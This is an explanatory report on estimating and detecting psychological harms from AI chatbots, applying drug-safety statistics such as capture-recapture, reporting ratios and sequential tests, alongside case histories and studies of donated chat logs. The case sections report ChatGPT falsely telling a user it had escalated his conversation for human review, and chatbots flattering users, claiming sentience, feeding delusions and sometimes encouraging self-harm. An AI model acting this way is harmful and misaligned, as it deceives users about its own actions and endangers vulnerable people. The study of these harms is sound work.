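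The largest published set of first-hand and family accounts shows how hard these influences are to separate. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Most of the harms with a reported start date began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering and separately gave ChatGPT a memory of past chats. The number of users was also growing. But the timing of the survey could explain part of the pattern. The median duration of symptoms was four months, so people filling in the form that autumn would tend to describe harms that began in the spring or summer.

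Self-driving cars allow a direct test of whether publicized cases are a steady fraction of the total, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which depends largely on the press. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two sources do not cover exactly the same events, so dividing one count by the other would not give an underreporting rate. But if the press picked up a constant share of collisions, the two counts would rise and fall together, and their correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Shifting the dates by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant correlation. Multiplying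 the number of incidents in the news by a fixed factor would therefore not have given the number of collisions.

### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Ecologists estimate how many animals they never saw by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking what share of a second catch is already marked. The same method, called capture-recapture, can use two incomplete lists of people to estimate how many people are on neither list.

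Suppose that a charity has 200 reports of people harmed by a chatbot, and that hospitals in the same region have identified 150 such patients. Thirty people are on both lists. The charity therefore knows about 30 of the hospitals' 150 cases, or 20%. If it also knows about 20% of all cases, its 200 reports imply a total of 1,000:

200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different people, which leaves 680 on neither. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small numbers, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives (201 × 151 / 31) − 1, or about 978. With only 30 matches, the 95% interval from chance alone is roughly 700 to 1,260.

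*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the simple version: nobody enters or leaves the population between the two counts, everyone has the same chance of being on a given list, being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other, and all the matches are correct. The paper applies a more elaborate version to deaths in Gaza.

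Independence is the assumption most likely to fail here. If hospital staff tell families about the charity, or if severe cases are more likely to reach both lists, the overlap grows. With 60 matches instead of 30, the estimate falls to 500 even though the true number is still 1,000. If families who have told a doctor feel that they have done enough and do not contact the charity, the overlap shrinks to, say, 10, and the estimate rises to 3,000. For serious psychological harm, an underestimate seems more likely, since a dramatic case attracts attention everywhere. The estimate would also leave out anyone who had no chance of appearing on either list, such as a man who lives alone, sees no doctor and thinks that nothing is wrong.

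Matching errors matter just as much. If the analyst misses 10 of the 30 matches because of misspelt names, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Ecologists have the same problem with animals they identify by DNA. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics that borrows the method, describes how laboratory errors create "ghost" animals that are never caught again, which inflates the population estimate. False reports to a charity would also inflate the estimate, because invented patients never go to hospital.

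Nothing in the result shows when any of this has gone wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log, in a test where the true number was known. In the main experiment, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs slightly more likely to lose the actions that one of them could not record anyway. When that extra loss was a fifth, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. A third list helps because an analyst can then estimate some of the dependence between pairs of lists, but one assumption about the unseen cases always remains untestable.

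Matching also requires identifiers, which a privacy-conscious charity removes. The Human Line Project took names and contact details out of its reports before giving them to Morrin and colleagues, so those researchers could not have looked for the same people in hospital records. If the charity still has the names, it and a hospital could use a cryptographic technique called private set intersection to count the people on both lists without seeing each other's names. Each organisation turns each person's name and birth date into a number and scrambles it with its own secret key. They exchange the scrambled lists in random order, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own key. The order of the two keys makes no difference, so a person on both lists ends up with the same code, and the organisations can count the matches.

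This protects the names, but it doesn't match misspelled names or link an online pseudonym to a patient. A hospital that submitted a list with only one name would learn from the count whether that person had contacted the charity, so the two sides would need to agree on a minimum list size. They would also need a legal basis for using the records.

### What differs for AI assistants

Users may not recognise a psychological harm as readily as they would a rash. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot has helped them make a historic discovery may feel better than ever. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, loss of insight (not recognising one's own illness) appeared in about 60% of reports from relatives, partners and friends but only 22% of reports from users themselves. Second-hand reports may simply describe more severe cases, but a reporting system open only to users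 would probably still miss many of the people who had lost the most contact with reality.

All four deaths in that collection were suicides, and all were necessarily reported second-hand. Such a death is counted only if a relative knows about the chatbot and can bear to describe what happened.

Only one second-hand report concerned a minor, although twelve of the users who reported for themselves were under 18. Parents may not know about the chats. The London girl's parents learned of them only when they took her phone. Press coverage, by contrast, lacks reports from children themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from three public databases and found no child's own account among them. It also notes that slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce an event that anyone would report.

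Some people see the harm and still value the assistant, including users of AI companions interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026). One said that a company deleted negative posts and blocked people who asked questions in good faith. Another had filed a formal disability-rights complaint against OpenAI and had no reply after more than a month. These users did complain, so their accounts can't explain why others stay silent, but their experience would discourage a second attempt. Users who are attached to a companion may also worry that a complaint will lead the company to change it. Attachment can also distort how users rate harmful conversations.

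Shame probably also keeps people from reporting harms, especially when the chats were sexual or romantic. The nearest evidence is about image-based sexual abuse, such as the sharing of intimate pictures without consent. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) notes that most victims of this abuse do not go to the police, and describes an experiment in which volunteers who tried to report such material to online platforms ran into obstacles.

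Reports come disproportionately from some places. North Americans supplied 69% of the Human Line Project accounts, and according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. An assistant used mainly in Indonesia could look safe only because its users didn't know about the reporting form.

### The missing estimate for AI

No one has published an underreporting rate for harms from AI assistants. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes AI harms as systemically underreported and treats database counts as a reasonable lower bound for most of them. That is probably right, but a lower bound doesn't show whether to multiply the counts by 5 or by 500. Applying the 94% rate from medicine would be a guess, since it mostly describes doctors and nurses reporting on drugs.

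A rough estimate of how many harms go unreported would be easy to get. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) cites a survey in which 10% of chatbot users said that following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them. They could have meant anything from a ruined dinner to a dangerous dose. A survey that asked what happened, and whether they had told the provider or anyone else, would show how often users don't report the harms they recognise.

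For serious harms that users may not recognise, a study would have to find cases without relying on reports. Researchers could enrol everyone admitted to several hospitals over a year with a first episode of psychosis or mania, or after a suicide attempt. Six months after discharge, they would put the same questions about AI use to each patient and, with permission, a relative, and read the chats of those willing to share them. They would ask everyone because doctors who ask only obvious heavy users will find only the cases they already suspect. The researchers would then check which cases had reached a provider, a regulator or a charity, counting only reports made before the interview because their questions could prompt later ones.

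This would produce two rates. The first would cover every adverse event after chatbot use, including illnesses that would have happened anyway. The second would cover only the cases in which independent clinicians suspected that the chatbot had contributed. The second rate is the fairer test of a reporting system, because families shouldn't be expected to report events that merely coincided with chatbot use.

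If the researchers found 300 suspected cases and 12 of them had been reported, the underreporting rate would be 96%, or 25 cases for every report. Allowing for chance, the true number of cases per report could be anywhere from about 15 to 43. Narrowing that range would require more hospitals, and estimating separate rates for each product or age group would require even more. The rate would also cover only people ill enough to be admitted.

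Providers could help update the estimate between such studies. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses used in an active study of the same eye medicines. For an assistant, researchers could compare the harms per million user-months reported by all users with the rate they find in a group they follow closely. This comparison doesn't require matching names, but the provider has to disclose how many people use the product, and the people in the study have to resemble other users.

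## Statistics for finding a signal in reports

Drug safety analysts rarely know how many people took a medicine or what share of its harms was reported, but they can compare proportions within a database of reports. If a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports, they call this disproportionality and treat it as a reason to investigate.

Suppose a regulator has 20,000 reports about AI assistants. Of these, 2,000 are about Model A, and 30 of those mention delusions. The other 18,000 are about other models, and 90 of those mention delusions.

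| | Delusions | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 1,970 | 2,000 |
| Other models | 90 | 17,910 | 18,000 |
| Total | 120 | 19,880 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of Model A's reports that name delusions, divided by the same share for the other models:

PRR = (30 / 2,000) / (90 / 18,000) = 1.5% / 0.5% = 3.0

The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/30 − 1/2,000 + 1/90 − 1/18,000), or about 0.21, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 4.5. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the two small counts, 30 and 90, so another thousand complaints about other harms would barely narrow the interval.

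The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (30 / 1,970) / (90 / 17,910) ≈ 3.03

The two results are close because delusions are a small part of all the reports.

Neither ratio measures risk. If Model A caused three times as many harms of every kind as other models, it would get three times as many reports, but delusions would make up the same share of them, so both ratios would be 1. A model with few other complaints could have a high ratio even if it caused an ordinary number of delusions.

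### Small counts and shrinkage

Analysts can also compare the observed count of reports with the count they would expect if Model A's reports had the same mix of harms as the whole database. The expected count is 2,000 × 120 / 20,000 = 12, so the observed count of 30 is 2.5 times the expected count.

This ratio is unreliable when counts are small. Suppose one of the other products is a little-used companion app with 40 reports, one of which mentions delusions. The expected count is 0.24, so that single report gives the app a ratio of 4.2, well above Model A's. In a database with thousands of combinations of product and harm, ranking by this ratio would put many such chance results at the top of the list.

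Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, proposed a simple correction, which pulls ratios towards 1 when there is little data. In the usual version, the analyst adds 0.5 to both counts and takes the logarithm to base 2. The result is the shrunken information component (IC):

IC = log₂((30 + 0.5) / (12 + 0.5)) = log₂(30.5 / 12.5) ≈ 1.29

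An IC of 0 means the count is as expected, and each additional point means a doubling of the ratio. The companion app's IC is log₂(1.5 / 0.74), or about 1.02, so it now ranks below Model A. The lower end of the 95% interval, written IC025, separates them further. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* approximates IC025 by subtracting 3.3/√(N + 0.5) and 2/(N + 0.5)^1.5 from the IC, where N is the observed count. This gives about 0.68 for Model A and −2.8 for the app.

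Adding 0.5 sets a fixed level of scepticism, whereas an empirical Bayes method estimates that level from the database. CRAN's *Empirical Bayes Metrics with openEBGM* (2026), a software guide, describes the statistician William DuMouchel's 1999 model. The model treats each count as a Poisson variable, the standard description of random events, whose mean is the expected count times an unknown true ratio. It assumes that the true ratios across the database follow a mixture of two gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. Typically one curve covers the many unremarkable pairs and the other the few with high ratios.

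Software fits the curves to all the pairs at once and combines them with each pair's own count. According to Oracle's *MGPS computations*, the resulting score, the empirical Bayes geometric mean, nearly equals observed divided by expected when counts are moderately large and is close to the database average, typically about 1, when they are small. Two curves may be too few because real signals vary in strength instead of falling neatly into signal and non-signal, according to rOpenSci's *Introduction to pvEBayes*. Chakraborty (2025) offers methods that estimate the distribution's shape from the data. A new AI reporting system with a few thousand reports would have little data to fit any of these, so the IC is probably the better starting point.

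### Thresholds and how well they work

The best-known thresholds come from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which used the Yellow Card database. They are at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and 4 is just above the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Model A exceeds all three thresholds, with 30 cases, a PRR of 3.0 and a chi-squared value of about 30.

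For the ROR, analysts customarily require at least three cases and a 95% interval entirely above 1. Model A meets this rule, with an interval that starts at about 2.0. It also meets the rule for the IC, which requires IC025 to exceed 0. *Evaluation and study of adverse reactions to imiglucerase* attributes the IC rule to the World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre in Uppsala.

The 30 reports might fail the empirical Bayes rule in *Risk of drug-related aggression in pediatric populations*, which requires the lower limit of the empirical Bayes score to exceed 2. The exact limit depends on the rest of the database, but it is about 1.8 if the analyst replaces the two fitted curves with the single gamma distribution that is equivalent to adding 0.5. The customary thresholds are conventions for deciding what to read first, and the same 30 reports would be a signal under three of them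 and possibly not under the fourth.

These methods find real drug reactions. Evans and colleagues applied their method to 15 newly marketed drugs with especially high levels of reporting and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably reflected the disease being treated, and 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The 70% is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many known reactions the method missed. In another evaluation, the best of five automated methods detected 87% of the reference signals with more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before the responsible committee began to investigate.

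Later comparisons found that the choice of statistic matters less than the choice of threshold. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises analysts who get too many false alarms to raise the minimum number of reports before raising the minimum ratio. The ratio tends to rise with the true risk, so a high cut-off would discard real but modest harms. For AI assistants, a 30% increase in risk would be modest by this standard but could still affect many people.

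The agency also tells organisations to measure performance on their own databases, because results from one do not transfer reliably to another. Measuring performance requires a reference list of known reactions, which drug regulators can compile from product labels. No comparable list exists for AI assistants. A regulator could begin with the few episodes that providers have acknowledged, such as the GPT-4o update that made the model overly flattering, but could not estimate sensitivity well from so few cases.

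### When underreporting cancels out

Both ratios use only reported harms, and the great majority of harms may go unreported. Under one condition, this underreporting does not distort the ROR.

Suppose that the number of reports in each cell is the true number of harms multiplied by a factor for the product and a factor for the type of harm. Let *p* be the factor for Model A and *q* the factor for other models, *r* the factor for delusions and *s* the factor for other harms. If the true counts are T₁ and T₂ for Model A's delusions and other harms, and T₃ and T₄ for those of the other models, the ROR is:

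(T₁*pr* × T₄*qs*) / (T₂*ps* × T₃*qr*) = (T₁ × T₄) / (T₂ × T₃)

Each of the four factors appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel. The result is therefore the same even if Model A's users report more because its report button is easier to find, or if people are ashamed to report delusions whichever model they use.

Suppose that people report 2% of Model A's delusions and 10% of its other harms, and that both rates are half as high for the other models. The true counts are then 1,500 delusions and 19,700 other harms for Model A, and 9,000 and 358,200 for the other models. The odds ratio of the true counts is 3.03, the same as in the reports, although the reports omit 90% to 99% of the harms in each cell. The PRR of the true counts is 2.89 instead of 3.0, because the factors cancel only approximately in that ratio.

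Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, worked this out for medicines and found that a reporting habit specific to one product and one harm does not cancel. For example, cancer patients on chemotherapy expect hair loss and rarely report it, while people who take an antifungal pill for unsightly toenails report it relatively often. Comparing the two drugs would therefore exaggerate the antifungal's share of the problem.

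News coverage can have the same effect. Without it, Model A might have 10 reports of delusions and an ROR of about 1. A run of articles about delusions among Model A's users could triple those reports to 30 and produce the whole signal.

This seems to have happened, at least in part, with a group of hay fever drugs. *Non-sedating antihistamine drugs and cardiac arrhythmias* (2002) compared Dutch reports from before and after the government ended over-the-counter sales of some of them. The ROR for irregular heartbeat was 1.37 (interval 0.85 to 2.23) before 1998 and 4.19 (interval 2.49 to 7.05) after the decision. The study concluded that the drugs might carry a risk, but that publications and media attention explained at least part of the increase.

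An analyst can calculate the ratio from reports that arrived before the first major news story, though for AI assistants there may be few such reports. Selective reporting is also less likely to explain a very high ratio. In the Dutch data that van der Heijden and colleagues examined, 30 of 542 reports about the painkiller diclofenac listed severe allergic reactions, compared with 91 of 16,857 other reports. The ROR was 10.8, and they thought selective reporting was unlikely to account for all of it. It could much more easily account for Model A's ratio of 3.

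The same paper describes a comparison that can remove even this bias. The ROR linking diuretics with signs of heart failure was 1.29 among patients not taking anti-inflammatory painkillers and 3.04, or 2.35 times as high, among patients taking them. If doctors' habits of reporting heart failure with diuretics were the same in both groups, they distorted both RORs by the same factor, so the ratio of 2.35 is unbiased.

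For an AI assistant, the feature could be memory of past chats. If Model A's ROR for delusions were 1.5 with memory off and 4.5 with it on, publicity about Model A that affected both groups of users equally would not explain the threefold difference, but publicity about memory itself would bias the comparison.

### Masking, chance and different users

A signal can also disappear when reports about other models increase. Suppose that a rival, Model B, is in the news and 600 more people report delusions after using it. Models other than A now have 690 such reports out of 18,600, or 3.7%, and Model A's PRR falls from 3.0 to 0.4 even though nothing about Model A has changed. Drug safety specialists call this masking. Recalculating the ratio without Model B corrects the problem, and is easy once someone suspects masking.

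Complaints about Model A itself can do the same. If the provider retires a popular persona and 2,000 users complain, delusions make up only 30 of its 4,000 reports. The PRR drops to 1.5, and its interval starts just below 1. A provider could exploit this by encouraging trivial complaints, so regulators should calculate a separate PRR using only reports of serious harms.

Chance produces more false signals when analysts test many pairs. With 50 products and 200 types of harm, there are 10,000 pairs. If no product caused harm and 2.5% of the intervals were above 1 by chance, the analysts would have 250 false signals. They can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false signals among all signals. *Post-marketing safety surveillance of tetanus, diphtheria, and acellular pertussis (Tdap) vaccine* limits it to 5% within each analysis and also requires the PRR, the ROR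 and two Bayesian methods to agree. All four methods use the same reports, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Correcting for chance does not help when products have different kinds of users. Patients on diuretics had more reports of heart failure than other patients in the Dutch data (ROR 1.58), but doctors prescribe diuretics for heart failure. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes two signals that later research did not support. One suggested that cholesterol-lowering statins cause the nerve disease ALS. The other linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney injury. That second signal disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with suitable alternatives instead of all medicines, and further studies suggested that the drugs may protect the kidneys.

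All four authors work for Takeda, a drug company with an interest in fewer published alarms, but their examples are fair. Their advice to treat disproportionality as a reason to investigate, and never as an estimate of risk, applies at least as strongly to AI.

### Choosing the product, the harm and the comparison

The calculation treats Model A as a single system, but its version, settings and system prompt (the standing instructions from an app's developer) can all vary. Splitting the reports too finely can hide the signal. Suppose Model A's 2,000 reports, including 30 of delusions, are divided equally among six versions. Each version has 5 reports of delusions where the analyst would expect 2, the same ratio of 2.5 as before, but its IC025 is about −0.4, so none would count as a signal. Pooling all the reports, however, could hide one harmful version among five harmless ones.

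Analysts should therefore record the app, model family, version and important settings separately, and search for excess reports at several of these levels. An excess that appears in one app but not in others using the same model points to the app's instructions or its users. An excess that begins with a new version, in an app whose users have stayed much the same, points to the update. The European Medicines Agency suggests a similar check for medicines whose manufacture or use has changed, which is to watch for sudden rises in a product's reports. That check would have suited the GPT-4o update better than disproportionality, but it can't distinguish a growing problem from a growing number of users.

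Someone also has to sort free-text reports into a fixed list of harms. One father writes that his son "thinks he's a prophet", another that his son is manic, and a third that his son has had a spiritual awakening. If these go under different codes, 30 reports of one problem may be split into ten groups of three. For medicines, the agency recommends searching at the second most detailed level of the shared medical dictionary, which has terms such as "delusion". Its rule for merging terms is to treat two as synonyms if someone reporting a single case, without a specialist's opinion, might not know which to choose. That rule would probably combine delusion with grandiosity, but not with insomnia.

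The dictionary's terms describe medical events. An AI list would also need categories such as financial loss from following a chatbot's advice or withdrawal from family, and coders would need written definitions with examples. The regulator should keep each report's original text so it can recode old reports when it adds a category.

The provider's staff should not code the reports. If they coded half of the delusion reports about Model A as "user dissatisfaction", its PRR for delusions would fall to 1.5. An independent team could code the reports for every product after software had removed the product names. Two people could code the same sample separately to measure how often they agree.

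A language model could code far more reports than people can, but some of its mistakes would distort the PRR. If it misses half of the delusion reports for every product, the PRR stays the same, as it does with general underreporting. But if it wrongly labels 0.5% of the reports that don't describe delusions, Model A's count rises to about 40 and the other models' count to about 180, which lowers the PRR from 3.0 to 2.0. For a rare harm, people should therefore check the reports that the language model labels positive.

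The choice of comparison group can change the result. Suppose that Model A is a companion chatbot and that 3,000 of the other 18,000 reports are also about companion chatbots, with 40 of those naming delusions. Compared with those products alone, Model A's PRR is 1.1, with an interval from about 0.7 to 1.8. Its users may resemble other companion users, or all companion chatbots may encourage delusions. Comparing Model A only with other companion chatbots would miss a harm they all share, but a high PRR against all products could come from either the chatbots or the kind of people who choose them. Regulators should publish both comparisons, along with one between each new version and its predecessor.

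### Testing whether one group is harmed more

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares groups of people who use the same product, whereas disproportionality compares products. The test requires each group's share of the users, but no chat logs. It also doesn't need the total number of users, unlike sequential tests that compare the number of harms with the number of people exposed.

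The analyst tests whether a group's share of reports about one harm is more than β times its share of users, where β is chosen in advance. If teenagers are 10% of users and β is 2, the analyst looks for evidence that they account for more than 20% of those reports.

A group may be overrepresented in reports because its members report harm more readily. Dai and colleagues therefore compare each group's ratio of reports to actual harms with the ratio for the whole population. If the group's ratio is at most *b* times the population's, and the test establishes that the group is overrepresented by a factor of at least β, then its risk of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The analyst can't calculate *b* from the reports, and has to assume it or estimate it from outside evidence.

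Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who repeats an ordinary significance test after each one will eventually get a false alarm. One of the paper's solutions works like a series of bets. For each group, a gambler starts with £1 and, before each report arrives, bets some of the money that it will come from that group. The odds would be fair if the group's share of reports were exactly β times its share of users. If the true share is no higher than that, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching £290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of wrongly flagging any of them at that threshold is at most 29/290, or 10%, however often the analyst checks.

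Dai and colleagues tried this on VAERS reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, took each group's share of vaccinations from CDC data and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8, two days before US regulators authorised a vaccine for those aged 12 to 15. A quicker test with only an approximate guarantee would have flagged the young men after 34 reports, on February 22. Raising β to 3 delayed the betting test's first alarm only to April 5.

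The result shows that a few dozen reports can be enough to identify a badly affected group, but the researchers had advantages that a regulator might lack. They already knew to look at myocarditis, although they note that published case reports could have prompted the search at the time. The CDC data gave vaccination rates by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so they multiplied the age and sex shares. Even without a vaccine, young men develop myocarditis more often than most people, so their overrepresentation alone would not prove that the vaccine was responsible.

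Specialists disagree about subgroup analysis of voluntary reports. Hammad and colleagues argue that men and women differ in how readily they seek care and in which diseases they get, and that the reports contain too little information to correct for these differences. The European Medicines Agency reports that calculating disproportionality separately by age or region improved sensitivity and precision in large international databases, but warns that small databases may not benefit. An AI reporting system would be small at first, so it may not benefit until it grows.

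Model A's 30 reports of delusions would be too few to detect a moderate difference. If 10% of its users were under 18 and minors made up 30% of the reports, the betting test with the same settings would need roughly 200 reports on average, even with the best possible stakes. The test also tends to take longer to flag a small group than a larger one overrepresented by the same factor, so it might take a long time to flag people with bipolar disorder.

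A regulator would have to obtain users' ages from the provider or a survey, and some children lie about their age. It would also have to judge how readily minors' harms reach the database. If parents rarely learn of the chats, *b* is below 1, and any excess the test finds understates the real one. But with many cases missing, the test could easily find no excess. The regulator should not take that as evidence that minors are safe.

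## Case histories, incident databases and social media

Classifying a report as "delusion" loses most of the detail about what the assistant wrote and how the user's beliefs changed. A few users and bereaved families have released full transcripts, which can show both.

### Two long conversations

Allan Brooks, the Canadian who complained to OpenAI about his weeks of delusion, let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyse his conversations with ChatGPT. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that the conversations ran to more than a million words. Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. It also convinced him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to alert the US National Security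 Agency.

Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Software could therefore have identified the conversation, but this would have helped only if someone had acted on the flags.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and later said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the case was marked for human review. These claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic flags exist. Such replies probably reduce reporting, because users who think the company already has their complaint have no reason to send another.

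Brooks was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team, offering the full transcripts. The team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he objected, he received a generic message about chatbot errors that advised him to press thumbs-down on bad answers. He then sent files of excerpts but still saw no sign that anyone who could change the product had read them.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that she had confided for months in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. She made no complaint, and her human therapist, parents and best friend did not know that she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found the conversation, which runs to nearly 1,800 pages.

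ChatGPT had recommended the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether Rottenberg contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether Rottenberg would have told somebody else if she had not had the chatbot. The public knows about the case because a friend looked at Rottenberg's laptop and Reiley, a journalist, chose to write about it. If Rottenberg had deleted the chats, probably nobody would have connected her death with AI.

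Families who sue can ask a court to order the release of records that users never had, such as internal safety flags, model versions and staff discussions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions seven lawsuits that two legal groups filed against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. In an earlier lawsuit, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, information that his family did not have.

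Lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can learn what a provider had recorded before a death. However, a complaint presents evidence selected by one side, and its claims remain allegations until a court has tested them. A settlement may also keep the records secret.

### Donated chat logs

Moore and colleagues studied transcripts from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom came from a support group. The transcripts contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers read samples, drew up 28 categories of message and had a language model judge which applied to each message, using the three before it as context.

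They then labelled 560 messages by hand, and the model agreed with the human majority on 78% of them. It made more mistakes in one of the most serious categories, messages expressing violent thoughts. Two researchers read all 133 messages that the model had put in that category and confirmed 82. They confirmed 69 of the 81 it had marked as expressing suicidal thoughts.

The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After the 69 suicidal messages, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm about 10% of the time. The figures on violence are harder to use because the paper says in one place that chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in 17% of cases and in another that they did so in a third.

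These transcripts show what the conversations looked like, including details no survey would have asked about, but they can't show which features made the conversations harmful. The researchers excluded transcripts with no sign of delusion and had no comparison group, so claims of sentience might be almost as common in harmless role-play. The same problem affects their finding that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were enjoying a conversation may have been more likely to express affection.

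*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison group. The 766 participants, ChatGPT users in the US, the UK and Canada, donated 187,093 conversations and completed a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had a higher percentage of conversations about mental health than the other participants (5.7% against 3.1%) and a higher percentage between 11 pm and 5 am (14.2% against 9.7%). ChatGPT suggested professional help about equally often to both groups, in 16.9% and 16.0% of their health conversations.

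The study suggests that a provider would do badly at identifying depressed users from their writing. Of the people the best model flagged, 34% had moderate or worse symptoms, compared with 25% of all participants, and the model missed about half of the participants with such symptoms. The questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, while the chats could go back much further, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT use affected anyone's symptoms.

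*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) collected full chat histories from paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected them from 300 people who used their legal right to a copy of their data. These projects can reach people who would never file a complaint. But someone in a crisis is unlikely to upload their chats for a small payment, and people with something to hide may not volunteer.

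### Judging whether a chatbot caused an illness

Clinicians can add a diagnosis and a medical history, which most transcripts lack. These details help because short accounts are often ambiguous. Morrin and colleagues report that when pairs of clinicians coded the 185 accounts of harm from the Human Line Project, they initially agreed 71% of the time on whether the person had delusions. But detailed clinical cases are still scarce. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that most knowledge of AI-associated psychosis comes from the press and reports on single patients.

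Drug safety reviewers use causality assessment to judge whether a drug caused the harm in a given case. They ask whether the illness began after the patient started taking the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped and whether it returned when the patient resumed. They also look for other causes and check whether a larger dose made the illness worse. The Naranjo scale, a ten-question form that Toronto researchers published in 1981, turns the answers into a score.

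Applying the scale to the case of the 13-year-old London girl shows where the method has problems, although the scale was not designed for chatbots. The table gives the five most relevant questions.

| Question | Answer in the London case | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Did the illness begin after use began? | Yes, after about three months of messages | +2 |
| Did it improve when use stopped? | Yes, but she was also receiving treatment | 0 or +1 |
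| Did it return when use resumed? | Not known | 0 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | Yes | −1 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | Not known | 0 |

The other five questions, such as those on drug levels in the blood and the response to a placebo, add at most one point. Her total is therefore between 1 and 3, which is rated "possible" on the scale. This is weak evidence, because a new ChatGPT user who caught a cold after their first chat would also score at least 1 for the timing alone.

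The order of events is only weak evidence that the chatbot played a causal role, because an illness could begin by coincidence within three months. A dated transcript could help more than a drug patient's medical history usually does. It could show when she first wrote about special powers, whether the chatbot had raised the idea before she did, and whether her 4 am messages had already begun.

Her parents took the phone at about the time that doctors began treating her, so it is hard to tell what caused her improvement. Episodes of mania also end eventually without any change in chatbot use. Resuming use would be more informative, but no doctor could ethically give the phone back to see whether the delusions returned. If a patient returns to a chatbot on their own and falls ill again, that is some evidence that the chatbot contributed, provided the patient has not also stopped sleeping or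 taking medication.

The question about other causes makes the biggest difference to the score. If the girl had had no infection, energy drinks or family history of mood disorder, it would have added 2 points instead of subtracting 1. Her total would then have been between 4 and 6, and a score of 5 to 8 counts as "probable". Several published cases also involve other possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarises the case of a 26-year-old woman whose psychosis centred on digitally resurrecting a dead sibling through a chatbot. Before it began, she had gone 36 hours without adequate sleep and had started taking a stimulant again.

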